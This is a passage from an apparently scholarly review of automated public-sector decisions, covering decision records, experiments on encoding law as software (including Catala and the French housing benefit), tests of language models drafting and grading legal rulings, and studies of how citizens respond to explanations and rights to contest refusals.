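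A record made at the time of a decision can still omit the real reason for it. An official might decide that the woman is abusing the system and then enter whatever leads to a refusal. The trace would document the norm check but not the suspicion that was the official's real ground. Brandes cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who warns that public bodies may offer retrospective justifications. Cobbe adds that the law may have to give the responsible official a way to prove that they used their own judgment and did not just accept the software's result. Most traces could not show this, because an official who agrees with the software after careful thought leaves the same click as one who agrees without reading.

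With fully automated decisions, by contrast, the trace of a rule-executing program does contain the actual ground, because no official had a different one. But someone still answered the household question earlier, when they built the data file or decided that people who share an address count as partners.

### What a record has to preserve

Brandes, an independent researcher, proposes a general test for decision records. The record must be true, and a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. The paper's examples are a disputed dataset label, the release of an image and a change in a clinical-trial registry, and Brandes does not claim that a good record meets a legal duty to give reasons. The questions still fit the woman's case well.

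| Question | Answer in her case | What the Amsterdam tool's trace would contain |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | She asked the city to cancel her bill | The request |
| Why was the answer not obvious? | She could be a lodger or a partner | Nothing |
| On what material did the authority decide? | Her form, bank statements and any reply | Only the values the official entered |
| Who decided? | The official on the case | That an official acted, but not which one |
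| Which rule applied, and how? | The limit for couples, because the official counted her friend as a partner | The encoded limit, without the legal article or the full derivation |
| What is the result, and how far does it reach? | No remission for this tax bill | The result |
| What does the result not establish? | That she has a partner for the purposes of other laws | Nothing |
| What has to stay true for it to hold? | The facts about her living situation | Nothing |
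| Can someone repeat the reasoning? | The calculation yes, the judgment about her friend only in part | Enough to repeat the calculation |
| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | With the body that hears appeals | Nothing |

The city could fill some of these gaps in the letter. It already has to tell her about appeals, and a standard sentence would be enough for that. The empty cell about why the answer was not obvious is harder to fill, because only the official knows what made the case doubtful.

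Adding compulsory fields would help less than one might expect. According to Brandes, software can check that the required fields are present, filled in and consistent with each other, but only a reader can tell whether the answers are specific enough to use. Nobody can tell from the record alone whether it is true. A good record can also describe a wrong decision, and it then allows a reviewer to find the mistake.

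To illustrate the limits, Brandes made 164 defective copies of three invented records, each copy with a single fault. A check of the record's structure caught the 51 copies that lacked a required property and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should have answered the ten questions were blank. Three further checks caught the remaining faults, but Brandes had written both the checks and the faults, so this is weak evidence about real records. More importantly, a false record, with a dissenting vote rewritten as agreement, passed every check. So did a truthful record of a misapplied rule, although a reader who worked through that record could see that the rule did not fit the facts.

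Brandes also examined one real statement of reasons from each of 25 online platforms. EU law requires platforms to explain why they restrict content, and the public database has a field for why the content breaks the rule. In 18 of the 25 statements, no free text explained this, and under a stricter reading the number rises to 24. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty". The sample is small, a language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, and platforms are not public authorities. Even so, officials with heavy caseloads have much the same reason to fill a compulsory box with something like "see file".

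Checking whether a record is true requires evidence from outside it, preferably from someone the decision-maker does not control. In the woman's case, this could be her account from the hearing or the friend's bank statement showing 400 a month marked "rent". An authority that keeps only the software's trace discards the evidence needed to check it.

### Reasons a person can use

The Court of Justice requires reasons to be clear and unequivocal, and a list of eFLINT events is neither for most people. German law allows an automated letter to use codes for its contents only if explanations let the recipient understand them unambiguously. A raw trace of eFLINT events would need similar explanations. A language model could rewrite the trace as ordinary prose, but it might add reasons that the authority never had.

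To judge whether an objection could succeed, a person needs to understand the steps and also know how far they were from a different outcome, which of their arguments the authority considered, which exceptions exist, and where and by when they can object. The trace contains the figures that show how far they were from the limit, but it cannot include an exception that the developer left out of the model.

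Conticelli discusses a hypothetical case based on a Dutch one. A restaurant owner applies on a government platform for a bonus to cover her losses in the pandemic. The final page states that she does not qualify but gives no reason, and the platform does not let her correct or resubmit the form. When she asks the office, it tells her that the page was the formal refusal. Nobody hears her before or after the refusal, and she cannot find out whether she made a clerical mistake. Even a rough trace would have helped her a great deal, since a printout of the failed condition and the value she had typed might have quickly shown her any such mistake.

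The woman who rents a room would get less from the same printout. She would learn that the city had counted her friend as her partner, which she might not have known and could now dispute. But she would have to guess whether to support her case with the bank statements, a letter from her friend or a photograph of the lock on her door.

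## Tests of whether software states and applies the law correctly

A printout of the failed condition would help the restaurant owner only if that condition matched the law. Researchers have tested how well people turn law into code by giving several people the same statute and comparing the results.

### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy rule

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen teams a short excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and up to five hours to build a web tool from it. Under the excerpt, debts from fraud, child support and alimony survive bankruptcy, as do certain student debts unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". The tool had to ask a debtor questions and predict whether the excerpt applied to their case. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. All 25 participants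 were advanced students or recent graduates with some work experience.

The structure of the excerpt is its easiest part. A person can have several debts, and no court disputes that each must be judged separately. Escher and colleagues tested all fifteen tools on invented debtors with different combinations of debts, and two gave correct and complete advice. Two computer scientists built one of these, and a team with a law student built the other.

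Several teams of computer scientists thought that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in school, and built this into their tools. One participant said this "doesn't seem right", but the team trusted its reading of the text. Other tools stopped asking questions once the user reported child support, so a user who also had student debt got no advice about it.

The law students mostly understood the excerpt, and the errors arose when they passed it on to their computer science partners. In their written outlines of the questions, they often left out whether a "yes" should lead to the next question or end the session. The computer scientists treated the outline as final, even when the law student corrected it aloud. In three of the six mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool.

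The mixed team that succeeded worked differently. Its law student read out passages from judgments, asked what each program file did, and finally wrote the instructions in a form close to code. One team is weak evidence for this method. The comparison between team types is also weak evidence, since one more correct tool from the mixed teams would have doubled their success rate. But having a lawyer on the team did not guarantee a correct tool.

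"Undue hardship" is the hard part of the excerpt, because courts apply one of two tests for it, depending on the debtor's location. Under the stricter test, the debtor must prove three things, including that repayment would rule out a "minimal" standard of living. Under the more lenient test, the judge weighs all the circumstances. None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left out the exception, so its tool treated all student debt as permanent.

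All the mixed teams noticed the ambiguity, and five of the six resolved it more strictly than the courts do. Three of those five used only the stricter test, and two merged the tests into one that no court applies. The sixth team told users to consult a lawyer. Many of the law students replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line because a program can compare an income with a number. However, many courts have cancelled the debts of people living above that line. One tool included a question about whether users would be unable to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities, although judges have accepted that a debtor may keep a pet or watch television.

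This pattern matters for a hardship clause in a tax remission. Lawyers who want a clean rule may choose a strict one, which leaves the applicant worse off for the sake of making the law computable. Escher and colleagues say they do not know whether this happens in general.

The participants did not notice their errors. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists and none of the six law students agreed that court clerks could use their tool to decide real cases. Sixteen computer scientists and four law students would have released it as advice for the public.

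Escher and colleagues gave their teams an afternoon, and a tax office would presumably give its developers more time. They also did not require the teams to write systematic tests, and they warn against applying the results to projects with large budgets and long timelines. The error rate in a professional project is probably much lower than 13 in 15, but the experiment gives no way to estimate it.

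### Three lawyers and one copyright act

*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people with the same training write the same code. Three legally trained research assistants separately encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. In the first week, they had up to 7.5 hours to encode four sections on fair dealing, the exceptions that allow people to use a protected work for purposes such as research or parody. In the second week, they encoded three other sections after meeting for two hours to agree on the basic terms.

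Witt and colleagues used Turnip, a language in which a coder defines terms, mostly statements that can be true or false, and combines them into if-then rules. To compare two coders, they divided the number of terms or rules that both had written by the average number per coder. They then tidied the code by hand, for example by making the names uniform, and measured again.

| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1, no meeting | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
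|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The figures exaggerate the legal disagreement because they compare the text of the code and ignore what it does. One coder used a single term for "research or study", while another used eight. A rule that reads "if A or B, then C" has the same effect as two separate rules for A and B, but a text comparison counts them as different. The coders also wrote exceptions in different ways, which Turnip allows. For example, one section gives the owner of a literary work, "other than a computer program", certain rental rights. One coder put "not a computer program" into the conditions of a single rule, while another wrote a general rule, an exception, and a third line that gave the exception priority.

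It would be more useful to run the same cases through all three versions and count how often the results differ. Each difference would point either to a misreading by one coder or to an ambiguity in the statute. The overlap figures cannot show how often the results differ, and with three coders and different sections each week, they measure even similarity only roughly.

Some problems remained after the tidying, including vague words, sentences with two possible structures, non-exhaustive lists, and provisions whose meaning depends on other provisions. Witt and colleagues therefore distinguish between checking that code follows the conventions of its language and checking that it matches the law as the courts read it. They also point out that a coder who rearranges a rule to suit Turnip may accidentally change its legal meaning. In Australia only a court can give the final answer on what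 the statute means, so even complete agreement between coders would not prove that they were right.

According to Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, developers historically saw encoding legal rules as close to word-for-word translation, and researchers now question that view.

### Rebuilding programs already in use

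Both experiments started from scratch and ended after days or hours. Researchers can learn about the programs that authorities run by encoding the same law again and looking for differences. Merigoux (2023) notes in *Experience report* that they seldom do this, since most academic projects have encoded parts of the law that no authority had yet automated. The main exception is the work of Denis Merigoux and others on Catala, the language that places code next to the text of the statute.

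An early test by the Catala team was the French family benefit, which depends on the number of children, the household's income and where it lives. The team encoded 27 articles of the Social Security Code in about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. They compared the results with the government's online simulator and found no differences, but then found an error when they read the simulator's public source code. Its programmers had missed that the income cap does not apply to families with one child in the overseas territories. They corrected the error after the Catala team told them.

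The team's test cases had not revealed the error, presumably because none involved a high-income, one-child family overseas. Tests cover only the situations someone thinks of, and a programmer who overlooks an exception is unlikely to test it. Here the public code made up for this gap. The simulator only estimates entitlements, so the error could have discouraged a family from claiming but did not itself reduce a payment.

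Reading code is not a reliable way to catch errors. *Catala* includes a small test in which 18 law students, none of whom could program, studied the encoded version of a section of the US tax code. The researchers had planted an error by changing a "less than or equal" sign to "greater than or equal". After a short introduction and a question session, seven students said that the code did exactly what the law says. The developers call this very encouraging after two hours of training, but five of the seven had missed the error.

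### Choices inside the French housing benefit

*Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022) describes the team's next, much larger project. The team wanted to compare the software that CNAF, the French family benefits fund, uses for housing benefits with the law. More than 5.5 million recipients share about €18 billion a year in these benefits, which the state calculates in six different ways. CNAF had published the older of its two programs, which dates from around 1997, but the team found the code unreadable. The newer program was unpublished and in a proprietary language, so the team wrote its own version from 106 pages of statutes and regulations. This version has 7,000 lines of code and took 50 hours of programming in pairs of one lawyer and one programmer, plus 120 hours of legal research and other work.

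Having to encode every sentence made the team notice choices that nobody had discussed. The application form asks for the date on which a child was conceived, which is medical information, probably because that date makes the calculation easier. The form also simplifies the family situations that an applicant can report, which may confuse people. The programmers may also have missed a borderline case between two of the benefits, in which the law favours the applicant. A companion article, *Rules, Computation and Politics*, sorts such choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization", in which something in the law drops out of sight.

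The developers made these choices while translating the law. None looks clearly unreasonable, and somebody had to design the form, but an applicant cannot tell which questions come from the statute and which from the software.

The law itself also contained errors. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another lacked a table of parameters. The government corrected both in an order of 29 July 2022. Until then, software that followed the first order would have used an amount nearly eight times too high, and a programmer could have avoided this only by overruling an official text on their own initiative. The team regards such slips as a normal part of writing regulations, which is a good argument for encoding a regulation before it takes effect.

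According to the interviews, the ministries that supervise CNAF cannot see its source code and lack the expertise to inspect or replicate it. CNAF chooses the targets that the ministries set for improving its software, and if it reports that it cannot implement a rule, the ministry rewrites the rule. Better code would not solve this lack of oversight. To give the ministries some independence, the team built a simulator that explains each step of the calculation and points to the relevant legislation. This part of the study rests on four interviews with ten ministry officials. CNAF's IT department hardly responded, so the findings reflect the ministries' view.

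The study does not establish how often CNAF paid the wrong amount, because the team had no access to CNAF's program and could not run real cases through both it and their own. It does show that a small group can rebuild the calculation of a complicated benefit in about two months of work, which suggests that independent checks are practical. French authorities have since taken some interest, and Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* mentions two proofs of concept, one with CNAF and one with the tax administration. The university also says Catala precisely matches the code to the legislator's intent, "without distortion or approximation", a claim that goes well beyond the evidence.

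*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the law and the algorithm that profiled unemployed people for the Polish labour administration, along with the backstage decisions that shaped the algorithm.

By 2024 the Catala version of the housing benefits had grown to 19,655 lines, including the legal text, which was too much to test adequately with handwritten cases. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that generates the cases. It runs the program on an invented household, then changes the inputs so that the calculation takes a different branch, and runs it again. This addresses the weakness in the family-benefit test, because the tool would try to generate the one-child family overseas, but only if the programmer had written a branch for that exception. The tool also cannot determine the correct amount for any household,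 so a lawyer still has to calculate it or at least judge whether the program's answer is plausible.

### Language models as encoders and judges

Language models could greatly reduce the work of drafting the code. As late as 2021, Catala's developers described attempts to automate the translation of law into code as unsuccessful. Researchers have since had models generate code in a legal programming language, with promising results on narrow pieces of law. The experiments with human encoders suggest that checking the code would then become the bottleneck. Reviewers would have to spot errors such as a reversed inequality sign, or a fluent, well-organised program that stops asking questions after child support, and most people in those experiments missed them.

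A model also has to start from the right text. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that chatbots used to invent legal sources, whereas models that first search a database of documents tend to cite real provisions that are out of date or taken out of context. The search looks for passages that resemble the question, and an old version of an income limit resembles it as closely as the current one. Amending laws make this worse because they usually state only the new wording, so a program has to apply the whole chain of amendments to know what the law was on a given day. De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, provides no measurements, but the argument fits a case like Amsterdam's retroactive remission ordinance.

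*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested language models under real exam conditions, including on drafting a reasoned ruling. The exam was part of the 2025 recruitment for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates had to be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience. They answered 50 multiple-choice questions, wrote a ruling on a set of facts within two hours, and had an interview. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B-v2.6, a smaller Polish model, took the two written parts. The Polish researchers had tuned the set-up on five earlier exams, and the models could draw on a database of Polish legal texts.

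The models achieved satisfactory scores on the multiple-choice questions, but none reached the pass mark for the ruling. The problems included invented content, wrong citations of legal provisions and weak argument. The office that supports the Chamber had initiated the study to see where models could help.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet date from spring 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so their exam results are poor evidence about today's models. The study has no scores for newer models, which would have to be tested to find out whether they pass.

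Another of its findings may hold for longer. Karp and colleagues also had language models grade the rulings, and the grades often differed from those of the official examiners, although the models' results had looked quite satisfactory in the preliminary trials. An authority that used one model to write refusal letters and another to approve them could be falsely reassured in the same way. Newer models may also grade better, but an authority would have to compare their grades with those of experienced lawyers before relying on them.

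Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, examine how the skill of advocates affects language models acting as judges. A decision-maker has to be open to argument, because otherwise a hearing is pointless, but the outcome should not depend on which side has the better advocate. They took 15 appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. OpenAI's o1 wrote summaries of the English and Irish cases, and the American summaries came from an existing collection. Some models then played advocates of varying skill for both sides, while others played the judge. If a judge model changes its answer when only the quality of the advocates changes, its decision depends partly on their skill.

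The test measures stability but not accuracy, because experienced judges had split on every case and there were no right answers. Suttle and Lillis also vary the order of the arguments, separate legal content from rhetorical style, and compare the models' assessments of argument strength with those of human experts. Earlier research they review found that larger models and models that reason before answering were harder to persuade, which suggests that the problem may shrink with newer models. Resistance to persuasion could also go too far, because a model that never changed its answer would be no use at a hearing.

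In a tax remission case, the woman who rents a room might write two confused paragraphs about her friend, while another applicant in the same position sends a letter that a lawyer or a chatbot has polished. If a model weighs the objections, the two could get different answers on identical facts. Polished writing can surely sway human officials too, so a fair test would compare models and officials on the same letters.

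### Misread rules, wrong facts and wrong qualifications

Software can reach a wrong result without making a mistake in its reasoning, because errors can enter before the reasoning starts. Take the couple with an income of 1,650 and a limit of 1,574, and suppose that the 1,650 includes 100 from the woman's mother. Without that money the couple would have 1,550 and could get the remission. There are at least three ways in which the refusal could be wrong:

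- The mother sent only 10, and someone typed 100. This is a wrong fact.
- She sent 100 to repay a loan from her daughter, and the official recorded it as income. This is a wrong qualification.
- She sent 100 as a gift, the city's rules leave gifts out of income, and the developer wrote code that adds up every incoming payment. This is a misread rule.

In each case the software compares 1,650 with 1,574 and correctly concludes that the official may not grant the request. The traces could be identical. Van Binsbergen and colleagues accept this limit for eFLINT, which automates only the assessment, and note that people may dispute the interpretation and the qualification in court.

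| Source of error | What a formal checker can catch | What would reveal the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Missing or impossible values, and conflicts between two files | The bank statement, or the couple themselves |
| Wrong qualification | A question that nobody has answered | Asking what the payment was for |
| Misread rule | Some contradictions between encoded rules, and cases that no rule covers | A second encoding, or a lawyer who compares code and law |

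A checker is good at catching a fourth kind of error, in which the official has the rule, the facts and the qualification right but takes a step that the rules forbid or omits one that they require. For example, it can catch a skipped hearing if someone has encoded the duty to hold one. The value of a norm-checking system therefore depends on how common such errors are compared with the other three kinds. None of these encoding studies measured that, though the PIP figures suggest that missing facts often cause wrong decisions about that benefit.

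The misread rule is the most awkward of the three, because a good trace can make it look like the law. As with a forgotten exception, nothing in the couple's refusal letter looks wrong. Every figure matches their bank statements, the letter accurately reports what the software did, and the official followed the software. But the city can refuse only under its ordinance and the national rules behind it, and the couple qualify under those rules. A court would want to know whether the refusal was lawful, and the trace is evidence only that the code produced it.

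An adviser could still find the mistake from a trace that showed how the software arrived at 1,650 and which article it relied on. Once one person has found the error, the city can search its records for every refusal that used the same line of code. That would be much harder if each official had misread the rule in their own way. The city would have to start the search itself, because the other couples have also checked their letters and found that the sums were right.

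## Experiments on citizens who receive explanations

Experiments have mostly measured whether people who receive explanations feel fairly treated. Access to justice depends on whether they understand the decision, notice any error in it, and object. For example, a couple might lose their tax remission because the code wrongly counts a gift from a mother as income. If they feel well treated and let the matter drop, they still pay a bill that the city should have cancelled.

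### Refusal letters with and without reasons

In the largest experiment comparing kinds of reasons, Henning and Langenbach (2024, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*) recruited 4,250 people who matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read three invented refusals by public authorities, to an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place close to home, and a graduate who wanted to join a master's programme in psychology.

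The letters came in ten versions, and each participant saw only one. An official had signed half of them, and the other half included a sentence stating that the decision was fully automated. Some letters gave no reasons, while others gave one of four kinds. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment on a seven-point scale, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings.

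| Reasons in the letter | Gain in fairness when an official decided | Gain when software decided |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the authority applied the relevant regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria, and what would have led to a different result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The criteria, and why this applicant failed to meet them | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Gains are measured in points on the seven-point scale, relative to a letter without reasons. When the letter gave no reasons, participants rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points lower than decisions signed by an official. Reasons about the applicant's own case reduced the difference to about 0.2 points. Reasons thus helped automated decisions most, but German law sometimes lets an authority omit them because it uses automatic equipment.

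This is encouraging for norm-checking systems, since a good trace could supply individual reasons. Telling the refused couple how far their income was over the limit would explain the refusal and show what would have changed it.

The first row of the table is less encouraging. A sentence that told the applicant nothing produced almost half the gain of the fullest explanation when an official decided, and a quarter of it when software did. For university admission decisions signed by an official, participants rated this empty sentence about as fair as the individual reasons. The general criteria were rated lower than the empty sentence there, perhaps because the text was much longer than in the other two scenarios. An authority that chose its letters by fairness ratings alone might choose the empty sentence in some cases.

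All the participants judged a stranger's refusal, nothing depended on their answers, and the criteria were fairly simple. Henning and Langenbach say it remains open how people respond to reasons when a decision is contested or involves discretion. The woman who rents a room from a friend has that kind of case. The city could state clearly in her letter that it counted the friend as her partner, and that explanation might make the decision seem more unfair to her.

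### Publishing the algorithm and explaining the decision

An authority can be open about its software by letting outsiders inspect it or by explaining its results to the people affected. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) calls these accessibility and explainability, which correspond roughly to system transparency and case transparency. The study tested both in two experiments, one on a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and one on suspected welfare fraud, where they have more.

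Explanations had a stronger effect on trust than access to the algorithm did. Some of the extra trust also went to the human decision-maker. The effects differed between the visa case and the fraud case, so they may depend on the type of decision.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in China in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*. They confirmed that explanations increase trust but found that access to the algorithm also matters. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*.

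Authorities would have a good reason to publish their code even if access did not increase trust, because outsiders can find errors in it, as the Catala team did with the French family benefit simulator.

In Japan, Naomi Aoki and three colleagues compared types of explanation in two survey experiments in December 2022. The participants were senior officers of Japanese companies, a less typical group of citizens. In one experiment, a ministry's algorithm had rejected a grant application from the officer's company. In the other, a tax authority's algorithm had selected the company for an on-site inspection. The University of Tokyo's *Explainable AI for Government* summarises both experiments.

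One group of officers learned that no explanation was available. The others read a general description of one type of explanation:

- how much each piece of input data influenced the result
- how outcomes were distributed across groups in the training data
- which earlier cases were most similar
- what would have had to be different for a better result

Some types of explanation improved the officers' ratings of the decision's fairness, accuracy or trustworthiness, but none made the tax inspection seem fairer. The detailed results differed between the two experiments. The officers read a description of the explanation, not the explanation itself, so the experiments measured how people respond to being offered one.

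Much of the effect may come from being offered an explanation at all. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on recommendations from police software. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations that gave people specific instructions for getting the service they wanted. Explanations of any kind increased both trust and behaviour that depends on trust. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the effort an authority makes to explain itself, regardless of what the explanation contains. This would also explain the gain from the empty sentence in Germany.

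Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, found that explanations made people more willing to accept algorithmic systems. The effect came mainly from a better attitude towards the systems and, to a lesser extent, from changes in what people believed about them. Concerns about privacy persisted.

People also say they want more than an explanation. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, participants judged proposed government algorithms that differed in several features. They preferred systems that gave notice, explained decisions, offered a hearing and kept a human involved. Accuracy had the most influence on how efficient they rated a system, but the policy area had the most influence on how fair and acceptable they rated it.

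### Adding a right to contest

An applicant who receives an explanation for a refusal may still have no way to use it. Dutch residents who are refused remission of municipal taxes are partly in this position, because they cannot take the refusal to a tax court. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of a right to contest the decision.

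The 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. The researchers varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a bank employee checked cases in which the software was unsure, and whether Kim could contest the refusal. Kim could contest it either by objecting and sending more information to the same decision-maker, or by asking a different person to decide again on the same information.

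The explanation had a large effect on how fairly participants thought the bank had informed Kim, accounting for about 22% of the variation in those ratings after setting aside the other factors. The right to contest had a smaller effect (14%) on how fair they thought the procedure was. Supervision by an employee had no detectable effect, and the data favoured no effect by about seven to one.

The overall fairness rating was 0.87 points higher for each extra point given to the procedure and 0.27 points higher for each extra point given to the information. These are correlations between answers from the same people, so they do not prove that a better procedure would raise the overall rating by that much. But they suggest that an authority should not expect good explanations to make up for a missing right of appeal.

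The participants were not very impressed by the right to contest, either. On a scale from -3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to express a view at -1.84 without a right to contest. The rating rose to -0.81 with the option to send more information and to -0.65 with a new decision-maker. Ratings of Kim's influence on the outcome also stayed below zero. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which no form of appeal made people see a decision as fairer.

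Yurrita and colleagues found that a right to contest improved ratings about equally with and without an explanation, although one might expect the right to be more useful to someone who knows the reasons for the refusal. This is probably because participants did not have to write Kim's objection, so they could approve of the right without noticing that Kim would have nothing to put in the letter if the refusal was unexplained.

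In an exploratory analysis, people who reported knowing little about AI gained the most from the explanation. This matters for benefits and taxes, because authorities cannot choose applicants by their technical knowledge. However, 23 of the 134 participants who saw an explanation commented that more information could make the decision harder to understand.

In a smaller preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people which explanations would best show someone what to use in contesting a refused home loan. They most often chose a combination that listed the weight of each factor and what would have led to approval. When asked what they would contest, 28 named the factors and their weights, and ten named the use of AI. A benefit applicant has different things to contest, because the law sets the criteria and the official or the software applies them. The applicant needs to know which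 income the authority counted and under which rule.

Yurrita and a different group of co-authors also interviewed 21 citizens who had rented out their homes. The interviewees wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. A letter can give a name and a phone number, but staff must also be available to take calls.

### Outcomes and procedures

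All the participants in the German and the loan experiments read about refusals of someone else's application. The design was sensible, because people judge a decision differently when they benefit from it. But it leaves out a personal stake in the outcome, which is probably what a real applicant cares about most.

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) challenged a common view in research on procedural justice that people will accept unwelcome decisions if the procedure is fair. To test how much the outcome matters, they ran 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high school students, and a further one with a random sample of 1,001 adults.

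The experimenters asked people which outcome they wanted, told them how the decision was made and what it was, and then asked how willing they were to accept it. In nine of the experiments, real school classes received about $290 on average and had to choose between giving it to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a celebration. The experimenters varied how the classes decided. Across the experiments, getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance about twice as strongly as the procedure did.

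One experiment shows why a fairer procedure had so little effect. The researchers asked 312 adults about a ban on religious symbols in schools, which either the local citizens or expert officials had decided. They estimated the effects in two steps, with the explanatory variables on scales from 0 to 1:

1. A vote by the citizens raised perceived fairness by 0.285.
2. Perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378 for a move from the bottom of its scale to the top.

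The vote could therefore raise acceptance through perceived fairness by only 0.285 × 0.378, or about 0.11. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.40, partly because people who got what they wanted also thought the procedure was fairer, a pattern found in 25 of the 27 experiments. In the national sample, which considered a ban on begging, the outcome had an effect of 0.42, while the procedure's effect of 0.02 was not statistically significant.

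The same calculation applies to the German letters. Giving individual reasons raised perceived fairness by about one point on a seven-point scale, but the effect on whether people accept a refusal could be much smaller.

Still, Esaiasson and colleagues studied policies that affect everyone, and none of their experiments varied the explanation that people received. They warn against applying results about such policies to decisions about one person, or the reverse, and they leave open whether procedures matter more in decisions about one person. They also note that several laboratory experiments closer to individual decisions found outcome effects much larger than the effect of procedure, which the experimenters had treated only as a check that their set-up worked.

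Some evidence comes from people with cases of their own. In *Dispute Resolution Outside of Courts*, Creutzfeldt and Bradford surveyed recent users of British ombuds services, which handle complaints out of court. The outcome featured strongly in their results as well. A survey cannot separate the effects of outcome and treatment as cleanly as an experiment, because people whose complaints succeed may also have been treated better.

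Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that researchers should judge procedures that let citizens take part in decisions against the way representatives decide now, not against an ideal of how citizens ought to behave. They illustrate this with gaps in perceived fairness between winners and losers, drawn from twelve experiments.

Their argument also applies to refusal letters. However good the letter is, a refused couple will never be as pleased as a couple who got the remission. The relevant comparison is with the letter the city would otherwise have sent, and by that standard the German experiment found a clear benefit. The two findings are compatible because reasons make a refusal seem fairer, even though most people would still prefer the money.

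Research on acceptance has also concentrated on what happens before a decision, as de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) point out. Their paper, *It's Not Over When It's Over?*, deals with what authorities do afterwards, the stage at which citizens receive a statement of reasons and have the chance to object.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Esaiasson and colleagues treat acceptance as something a government wants, which is reasonable for a lawful policy that some people dislike. Acceptance of an individual decision, however, is desirable only if the decision is right. People who accept a refusal because they feel they understand it may understand less of it than they think.

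Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) show in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people who merely believed they could get an explanation of an algorithm felt that they understood it, even if they never read the explanation. The belief also made them feel empowered, and the false sense of understanding could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. The work comes from consumer psychology, and benefit claimants may read explanations more carefully than consumers do because they have more at stake.

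The nine works discussed above that tested responses to explanations, or to the prospect of one, differ sharply in which outcomes they measured:

| Outcome | Works that measured it | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling fairly treated | Four, and four others measured trust or acceptance | Mostly ratings |
| Understanding | Three | How clear the information seemed, or how well people felt they understood |
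| Spotting a wrong decision | None as a main outcome | |
| Choosing to contest | None as a main outcome | Yurrita and colleagues only asked people which explanation would help someone do it |

Even the second row rests on weak evidence. Henning and Langenbach asked participants how understandable the decision was, and the answers correlated strongly with how fair they found it. Understanding a decision may make it seem fairer, or people who find a decision fair may also rate it as understandable. A question with a right answer, such as which limit applied to the couple, would test whether participants understood the letter.

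Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, similarly criticises most studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves and ignoring the decision subject's right to contest the decision. Yurrita wants explanations to cover the reasons for developing and using the system as well as the result. For the couple, this could include who decided that the program should add up every incoming payment.

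### Clear explanations of wrong decisions

A clear and polite letter could persuade people to accept a decision that they ought to challenge. If a city refuses 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly, and a fifth of those refused object whether or not the refusal was right, the city gets 200 objections, of which 20 are justified.

Now the city introduces a better letter and the number of objections falls to 100. If the letter has only reassured people, ten of those with a wrong refusal still object, and the city corrects half as many mistakes as before. If it has helped people judge their own case, perhaps 60 of the wrongly refused people object, and the city corrects three times as many mistakes as before. Total objections fall equally in both cases, and fairness ratings might rise equally, so the city could distinguish the two effects only by counting how many wrongly refused people object.

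Which of these happens probably depends on the type of mistake. In the couple's case, the letter might list "payment from mother: 100" as income. They would probably notice if the figure were wrong. If the payment was the return of a loan, they would know that but might not know that it mattered. If the programmer had overlooked the exception for gifts in the city's rules, the couple would have to know about it already, because the letter would not mention it.

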